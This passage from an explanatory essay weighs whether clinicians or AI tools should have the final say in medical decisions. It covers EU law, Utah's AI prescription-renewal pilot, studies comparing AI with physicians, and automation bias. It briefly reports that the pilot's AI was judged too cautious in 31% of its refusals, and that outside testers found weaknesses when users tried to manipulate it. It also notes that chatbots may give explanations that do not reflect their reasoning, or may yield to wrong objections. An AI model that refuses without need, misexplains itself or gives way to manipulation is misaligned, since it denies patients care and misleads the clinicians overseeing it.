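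The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

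Annex III covers emergency patient triage, systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare and other essential services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. A European counterpart of the home care algorithm would therefore probably face the 2027 date. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, so most image-reading software would fall under the 2028 date. The rules probably don't cover software that private insurers use to refuse individual claims, because the insurance entry includes only risk assessment and pricing. They also mostly don't cover a doctor's use of a general chatbot on her own phone, because the maker doesn't offer it as a medical device.

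### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final step.

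A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and told her roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank generally couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

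Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. It also requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention and a chance to contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The Court ruled on credit, but its reasoning could cover a care-funding score that officials follow almost every time, or a triage score from an outside company that determines which patients see a doctor. It would not normally cover an image-reading tool whose flags a radiologist weighs against her own reading. The boundary is unclear because the judges gave no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement does not prove that a practitioner is deferring to the tool. A radiologist who agrees with an excellent tool on 98% of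 scans may have judged every one of them herself. A better measure would be how many deliberately wrong outputs practitioners reject in test cases.

The ruling also fits best where one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. A hospital that does both can't claim that it lacks the explanation, so the argument about a gap is weaker, and the dispute would be over whether its staff took a real part in the decision. Article 22 also doesn't give a practitioner the final decision, because the person who intervenes could be an administrator.

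### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require because they are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones. Yet the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review and approval before they start using it.

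The signature of the doctor with 300 approvals an hour reassures patients and regulators, but by the figures above she would catch only about a tenth of the errors. A hospital that bought the software because "a doctor checks everything" would have overestimated the protection her review provides.

Still, oversight that fails in one place can work in another. A clinician can examine the patient, repeat the scan or phone a relative, and learn things the algorithm's data didn't include. Removing the clinician also wouldn't necessarily remove the algorithm. A health service short of staff might run it alone, leaving patients without someone who catches some of its errors and could explain the decision to them. Green could accept most of this, since he asks for evidence about oversight rather than an end to it. His argument is most convincing when a risky tool is considered acceptable mainly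 because a clinician oversees it, and nobody has measured how many errors the clinician catches.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Some systems are meant to act without a practitioner deciding each case. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), it was the first state-approved programme in the US to let AI take part legally in such decisions.

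The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with the records of Surescripts, a network that holds data on dispensed drugs. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug or change a dose, and the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include no controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

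The agreement reduces physician review in phases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office has since changed the condition for leaving phase 1 from the first 250 patients to 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs.

| Phase | Renewals | Physician review | Can the review stop that renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | All, before the pharmacy receives them | Yes |
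| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | All, afterwards | Not before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 3 | Later patients | 5–10% each month, afterwards | Not before it reaches the pharmacy |

From phase 2 onwards, physicians control the system but not the routine cases, though they keep formal authority. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy counts it as signed and approved even if the physician only set the protocol the AI follows. A physician's name on a prescription usually suggests that the physician thought about the patient, but these renewals don't require that. The Office also tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be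 the named prescriber.

#### The case for the pilot

Supporters first point out that prescription renewals can be hard to get. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. Doctronic planned to charge $4 per renewal in the early phase, IT Brief UK reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that link patients' failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 US deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs a year.

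The pilot could prevent only a small part of that. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would be 37,500 deaths a year nationwide, but his examples of friction include patients being unable to afford their drugs, which a faster renewal wouldn't fix.

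Officials also compare the software with what doctors do now. In many practices, a covering clinician approves prescription renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. This is a fair point, because the software shouldn't be compared with a careful, unhurried physician if patients rarely see one.

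#### What the software can't see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but a full medical record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that such facts matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, without making either compulsory. A strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah's adults.

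The Office proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the software would ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding inside the skull and planned procedures, and would refer any "yes" answer to a physician. Patients would also need regular physician visits. The Office has removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list.

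The patient's own doctor may not know that Doctronic has renewed a prescription. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor, although the renewal does reach Surescripts, where the doctor's records system may pick it up. The doctor therefore has little chance to object, even if she had planned to stop the drug.

#### Results and objections

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The share of renewals judged appropriate rises to 97% under a lenient measure that requires approval from only one of the two physicians. Where the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases.

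These results come from a small sample judged by the company's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. They are well below the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Doctronic has advertised (Fortune, 2026), but that figure comes from a company study of a different task, treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits. Perfect agreement isn't a sensible target, because doctors disagree among themselves. Slides from the State of Utah indicate that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

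Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) objected that the board had conducted business outside its public meetings, but promised to involve the board more, and the two now have a working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

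Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, in which a physician could stop any of the AI's renewals. The results so far are therefore little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision from the Office.

Utah has gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose app can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. The law professor Sara Gerke notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA clearance. In the Doctronic case, the FDA has signalled that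 it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### The patient's say

The practitioner's final decision is still subject to the patient's refusal, even when refusing is dangerous. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who can't consent, but they generally can't override a valid refusal made earlier.

The patient's consent also matters when the practitioner and the software disagree. Suppose an AI tool recommends surgery for a painful knee and the surgeon recommends physiotherapy. If both are reasonable, the surgeon shouldn't decide alone, because the choice depends on how the patient weighs pain, risk and time off work. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if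 a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. Under this ruling, the surgeon would not have to report every AI suggestion she rejects, but she should mention surgery if it is a reasonable alternative, whether or not the AI suggested it.

A patient may also want a person to assess her. In Utah's pilot, she must consent to take part and can ask for a physician at any point without giving a reason. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a similar right when an automated decision is based on a contract or on her explicit consent. Such a request can bring a practitioner back into the decision, but it does little if that person has no time to look at the case or no power to change the result. The patient also needs to know that software made the decision. Someone whose low triage score has put her at the bottom of a queue may not realize there is anything to question.

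Refusal protects people from care they don't want, but it doesn't help those who want more than the system allows. The 82-year-old man can turn down the home help the algorithm allocates him, but refusing won't get him the extra hours his assessor thinks he needs.

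## What a disagreement between AI and practitioner shows

An AI output can conflict with a practitioner's judgment without either being wrong. The home care dispute, for example, is partly about how much society should spend, which more facts would do little to settle. It therefore makes sense to look for the cause of a disagreement before asking who should win it.

### Causes of disagreement

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The treating doctor, Dr Parker, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. Guidelines allow both, because the evidence on treating such small clots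 is mixed.

Dr Parker and the software may disagree because they have different information. The software has the scan and perhaps the record, while Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. If the software accepts these facts, she can enter them and see whether the recommendation changes. She should also check what information the recommendation used, since the record may contain a blood result that arrived after she last looked.

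An AI tool and a practitioner with identical information may still interpret it differently, for example when judging how much an old bleed should count against treating a new clot. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such disagreements are inevitable if there is no objective baseline for acceptable risk. Purely factual disputes are easier to resolve. Another reader or a repeat scan can often settle whether a bright speck on a head scan is blood or calcium.

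An AI tool and a practitioner can disagree because their recommendations have different goals, and no scan will resolve that kind of disagreement. The software's recommendation is meant to prevent another clot, while Dr Parker's is meant to prevent a bleed. The patient should hear about both risks and choose.

Finally, somebody may have made a mistake. A nurse may have typed a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, or a radiologist near the end of a night shift may have skipped an image. Staff then only need to correct the mistake and report it, without weighing opinions. Reporting matters more when the software is at fault, because the fault will affect every similar patient until someone fixes it.

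A doctor in a disagreement usually doesn't know which of these causes is responsible, and there may be more than one. She can start with the easiest checks, such as whether the software had the right patient and the right numbers. Pozzi and colleagues advise against a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary so much and both the doctor and the software may be wrong. That is a good reason to avoid deciding in advance whose judgment should prevail, but not a reason to avoid agreeing on an order of checks.

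They also suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, as a compromise between her plan and the software's. Compromise can work for doses, but not for factual questions such as whether there is blood in the skull. A halfway treatment can also sometimes combine the risks of both options.

### The disputed brain bleed

The software flags a bleed on the head scan of the 74-year-old woman on blood thinners, but the radiologist reads the scan as clear. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92%, and the radiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one on a given scan doesn't change the chance that the other makes one, and that 2% of scans show a bleed, or 200 out of 10,000. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

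| Software | Radiologist | Bleed | No bleed | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Bleed | 171 | 31 | 85% |
| Flag | Clear | 19 | 753 | 2.5% |
| No flag | Bleed | 9 | 361 | 2.4% |
| No flag | Clear | 1 | 8,655 | 0.01% |

The woman is in the second row. The probability of a bleed that the software flags and the radiologist misses is 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0019. The probability of a clear scan that the software flags and the radiologist correctly clears is 0.98 × 0.08 × 0.96 = 0.0753. The probability that she has a bleed is therefore 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.0753), or about 2.5%.

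The radiologist is therefore very probably right, because bleeds are rare and not because she reads scans better than the software. The flag multiplies the odds of a bleed by about 12 and her clear reading divides them by almost 10, so the probability stays close to the 2% that applied before anyone looked. The two readings also nearly cancel in the third row, where she reports a bleed, the software raises no flag, and she is almost always wrong.

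The chance of a bleed after a disagreement depends mostly on the base rate, so the base rate has to fit the unit and the patient. In a unit where 20% of scans show a bleed, the same disagreement leaves about a 24% chance of one. The woman's risk is presumably also above the hospital's average, since she hit her head while taking a blood thinner. A doctor who knows this has good reason to take the flag more seriously than the table alone would justify.

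A second reading can be worthwhile even when the radiologist is probably right. Suppose a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as the burden of a second reading, counting both money and harm to the patient. If the second reader would catch any bleed she missed, the reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a missed bleed exceeds 1 in 200, or 0.5%. At 2.5%, she should get a second reading, even if the second reader would catch only a quarter of the bleeds she missed.

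The independence assumption is doubtful, since both readings come from the same image and a faint bleed is hard for both the AI and the practitioner to detect. But the conclusion holds without it, because with these error rates the chance of a bleed in the disputed scans must be between about 1.3% and 4.9%, however the errors overlap.

If the second reader also finds nothing, the chance of a bleed falls to about 0.3%. This is below the threshold, so the hospital can reasonably stop there. The real chance is a bit higher, because two radiologists tend to miss some of the same bleeds. If the second reader sees a bleed, the chance rises to 36%, which is easily enough to keep the woman in hospital and repeat the scan.

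### The accuracy argument against the final say

The software and the radiologist in this example are about equally good. Some critics think that software is now often better, and that giving practitioners the final say therefore harms patients. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Statistical prediction usually matches or beats practitioners' judgment.
2. Practitioners can't reliably pick out the cases in which the software is wrong.
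3. So their overrides replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.
4. Patients do better when decisions are more accurate.
5. So practitioners should not have the final say on questions where all this is true.

#### Statistical and clinical prediction

The first premise is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl drew the same conclusion from nearly 100 studies in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989).

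In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, William Grove and colleagues found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than practitioners on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical methods were substantially better in 33–47% of studies and practitioners in 6–16%. The two were about equal in the rest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that statistical methods match or beat practitioners, but not that they consistently beat them. Many of the predictions concerned matters like reoffending or success in training, which are quite different from reading a scan.

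Grove found that practitioners did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which is awkward for defenders of clinical judgment. Meeting the person gave practitioners more information, but apparently they didn't use it well.

#### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best objection to the second premise. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs. The same reasoning applies to the daughter who is about to move away and to a patient who halves his tablets to save money.

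Some cases are real exceptions to a rule, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many. They cite a study by Leli and Filskov in which a rule identified 83% of cases of progressive brain dysfunction from test results, against 58% for experienced clinicians. When the clinicians could see the rule's answer, they reached 75%, which was still lower than the rule alone.

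Overriding software improves accuracy only if the overrides are right more than half the time. Suppose software gives the correct yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrides it in ten. If the software was wrong in six of those ten, the total rises to 92 correct. If it was wrong in only three, the total falls to 86. A doctor who picked her ten cases at random would be right about once, so she has to be far better than chance at spotting the software's errors. This gets harder as software improves, because it makes fewer errors.

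Nobody has a general figure for how often practitioners are right when they treat a case as an exception to the AI's recommendation. They should be right most often when they know important facts that the software lacks.

#### Unequal errors

The arithmetic above counts all errors as equally bad, but in medicine they rarely are. Overrides that lead to a second reading or another night in hospital may be worthwhile even if they are wrong nine times in ten, while overrides that cancel treatment should be right more often. The accuracy argument is therefore weaker against a practitioner who adds caution than against one who dismisses a warning, and a hospital could reasonably treat the two differently.

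The argument would justify taking the final say away from practitioners only on a specific question where someone has measured both the software's accuracy and practitioners' overrides. It doesn't show that the software should run without audits or choose between treatments on a patient's behalf.

### AI alone, practitioner alone, and both together

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and his co-authors, makes the modern version of the argument. It claims that where AI is consistently better than people at a task, keeping a person in the loop can make care worse. Much of the debate is about whether studies of physicians support this.

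#### Two earlier experiments

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. Both groups could use ordinary reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8 points, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

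The trial can't tell us whether doctors overrode better advice from GPT-4, though people often read this result that way. The physicians had to decide what to ask GPT-4, so some may never have seen the answer it would have given to a well-written prompt. Others may have seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it. The trial's paper suggests both explanations, but the trial didn't test either.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; experiment first circulated in 2023) comes closer to testing how practitioners use AI advice. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the contextual information did.

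The AI was good enough to have helped. It beat 78% of the 227 radiologists at separating patients with a condition from those without it, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report. Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. The second mistake is also a simplification in the brain-bleed table, and it matters more for someone who has to estimate a probability than for a hospital with a threshold as low as 0.5%.

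Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues think each case should go to either the AI or a person, and rarely to a person with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, has proposed that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would prevent many disagreements because many cases would get only one opinion. It could improve overall accuracy, but nobody would notice when the AI made a mistake with high confidence.

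#### Newer comparisons

A table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, covers eight studies of language models. Three scored physicians alone, AI alone and the two together: the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, their 2025 trial on managing patients, and a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues on difficult published cases. The other five compared physicians with AI but did not test the two together. They include 2026 studies by Brodeur, Ferber and Liévin and their respective colleagues.

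| Study | Design | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnosis; 50 physicians, 6 written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 | Management; 92 physicians, 5 written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions; 20 physicians, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Brodeur, 2026 | Second opinion at emergency triage; 76 real cases | 55.3% | not tested | 67.1% |
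| Ferber, 2026 | Diagnosis in a simulated emergency department; 10 physicians, 311 cases from real records | 78.1% | not tested | 87.8% |
| Liévin, 2026 | Suitable plan at first visit; 21 primary care physicians, 100 scenarios with actors | 72% | not tested | 95% |

AI alone scored highest in every row. Physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it, though only slightly in the first trial, and they nearly tied with the AI in the 2025 management trial. The three-way studies therefore give some support to the claim that a physician using a good model can do worse than the model alone, but no support to the claim that AI makes physicians worse.

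The AI scores probably understate what current models can do, because the studies used GPT-4, o1 and other models that newer ones have since surpassed. But the tasks probably make AI look better than it would in practice. In most of them, the AI received a tidy written case, so a person had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. In the Liévin study, the physicians also had to use an unfamiliar text chat. The Brodeur study found a smaller gap between AI and physicians on real emergency cases (12 points) than on its tests of management reasoning, where the AI scored 89% and physicians 34%.

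Emanuel and his co-authors also rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the essay, teams of people and AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial stake in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

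They make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. That fits the brain-bleed example but seems at odds with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AI beat most radiologists but didn't help them. Results in radiology seem to depend on the finding and on how the software presents it, so a hospital would be wise to test its own tool before relying on either view.

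#### What the reviews found

The broadest recent survey looks much more favourable to human-AI teams. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and classed the results of 121 (86%) as positive. AI for detecting bleeding in the skull did best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

This doesn't refute the accuracy argument, because "positive" mostly meant that people using AI did better than people alone. Emanuel claims that AI alone would do better than people using it. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared people with and without AI, and only 36 of those also reported how the AI did by itself. Some positive results concerned speed or users' acceptance, which are weak evidence of who was right. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness.

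Few of the studies followed patients. Among the 26 on treatment decisions, four measured effectiveness by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis. A correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it in time, and a study that ends with the diagnosis can't show whether anyone did.

Other reviews are less positive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found mixed results, often with no clear explanation of why a tool helped or failed to help. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that clinicians working with language models did not always outperform AI alone. It describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

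The evidence supports the first premise for diagnosis from written cases, but the second is largely untested. To test it, researchers would have to show practitioners a fixed AI output, record every override, and find out which overrides were right. Experiments that give practitioners deliberately wrong advice do part of this by measuring how often they catch an error.

### Owning the outcome

Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman reply to such arguments in a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Both know the evidence, having co-authored the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records.

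UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) argues that choosing a treatment after a diagnosis means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that there is often no single correct answer. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants may have been healthier than the patient or wanted different things. Departing from the textbook answer is therefore often good medicine, and the article adds that "someone must answer for that deviation".

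A scoring rubric can reward the standard plan more easily than it can reward a doctor for noticing that a patient would never manage four doses a day, so the high AI scores for management reasoning carry less weight than those for diagnosis. They still matter, because patients in ordinary circumstances should usually get the standard plan, and physicians in these studies often failed to recommend it.

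However, if the right choice depends on the patient's goals, as with the painful knee, the decision is the patient's. Helping her make it takes skill, but that skill doesn't entitle a doctor to overrule the software on a factual question, such as whether the scan shows a bleed.

Parsons and Rodman also reply that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". She may expect to see the patient again, too. This is plausible, but having something to lose can distort decisions as well as improve them. Fear of complaints leads some doctors to order unnecessary tests. Studies would have to measure whether accountable clinicians make better decisions than accurate software, and Parsons and Rodman offer an argument rather than data.

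They add that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. This condition counts against many current arrangements. A doctor who signs 300 outputs an hour doesn't meet it, so their argument doesn't support keeping her signature. The argument is strongest for decisions like Dr Parker's, where the doctor knows the patient and has time to think.

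### AI as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a different approach, a "rule of disagreement" that doesn't depend on whether the physician or the AI is more accurate. The physician makes a diagnosis, and an AI system then makes its own. If the two match, the physician can go ahead. If they conflict, she must ask another physician.

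One argument starts from how doctors handle disagreements among themselves. When a colleague disagrees with a physician, she should become less confident, because he is roughly her equal. They can discuss their reasons, and one of them may change their mind. Diagnostic software gives an answer without reasons of this kind. Methods that highlight what influenced its output help, but the physician has to interpret them herself. If she disagrees with the software, she can't confirm its diagnosis or explain why she rejects it. She also can't share responsibility with it, as she could with a second physician.

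Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician whose trusted colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can ask him about it. They think she should neither simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record, nor ignore it, because he may have noticed something she missed.

Today's language models weaken one step of the argument but do not affect the point about responsibility. A physician can ask a chatbot why it suggested a diagnosis, object to the answer and get a reply. This looks like an exchange of reasons, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output, and the model may accept a wrong objection if the physician states it confidently.

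#### Should agreement count?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and an AI system can reach the same answer for different reasons, or both be wrong. They argue that if disagreement requires another physician, so does agreement, and then AI would take up doctors' time instead of saving it. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call the danger of agreeing on a wrong answer "false confirmation".

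In the brain-bleed example, this objection seems to apply when the software and the radiologist agree that there is a bleed, but not when they agree that a scan is clear. When they agree that a scan is clear, the chance of a bleed is about 0.01%, and it stays near 0.1% even if the radiologist misses every bleed that the software misses. Both figures are well below the 0.5% that would justify another reading. But when they agree that there is a bleed, they are wrong 15% of the time. If both mistake the same harmless marks for bleeds, more than two-thirds of those findings could be false. Agreement on a bleed therefore deserves a second look before anyone reverses a blood thinner, and in practice a neurosurgeon would often provide one.

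The rule also would not use up all the time that AI might save. In the example, the software and the radiologist disagree on 1,142 of the 10,000 scans, so about 11% of the scans would need another radiologist. That would save a lot of work at a hospital where two radiologists now read every scan, but add work at one where a single radiologist reads each scan. The added work would be justified only if it caught enough bleeds.

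#### Order and time

The rule works only if the physician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians might look at the AI's answer first and fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis.

That independent check may worsen average results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one followed the other. For a head scan, where a missed bleed can kill, there is a good case for keeping the independent check even if average results are worse.

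Urgent cases are harder. Pozzi and colleagues note that a lung clot needs prompt treatment, so waiting for another physician could harm the patient. The patient might also end up with three conflicting recommendations. The delay is a serious concern at a small hospital at night. Conflicting recommendations are less of a concern, because a third opinion still shifts the probabilities even when it doesn't produce agreement.

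Kempt and Nagel's rule requires a second physician, but a practitioner can sometimes meet the duty to look again alone. A radiologist can recheck the part of the scan that the software marked, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient again or order another test. If there is no time for that, the doctor can start with whichever option is easier to reverse and ask a colleague as soon as one is free.

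## How practitioners respond to AI advice that is wrong

A practitioner's final say protects patients only if she rejects bad advice and accepts good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A radiologist may report a bleed that isn't there because the software flagged one, or miss a real bleed because it flagged nothing. The opposite failure is unwarranted rejection, in which a practitioner dismisses a correct output without a good reason. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject correct output "algorithmic aversion".

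### What an override rate leaves out

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors override an AI tool, but the count doesn't measure how often they follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. A doctor who overrides ten of 100 outputs has an override rate of 10% whether all ten were wrong or all ten were correct.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that US prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about prescribing for patients with poor kidney function. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

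A better measure would separately report the share of wrong outputs that practitioners reject and the share of correct outputs that they accept. Wrong outputs are hard to identify in ordinary care, so researchers usually introduce the errors themselves. They also need to know how practitioners perform without the advice, since a doctor can reach the same wrong answer on her own.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

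In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and the physicians could also use ordinary reference sources. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

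In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse through the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received, which a careful reader had a good chance of noticing.

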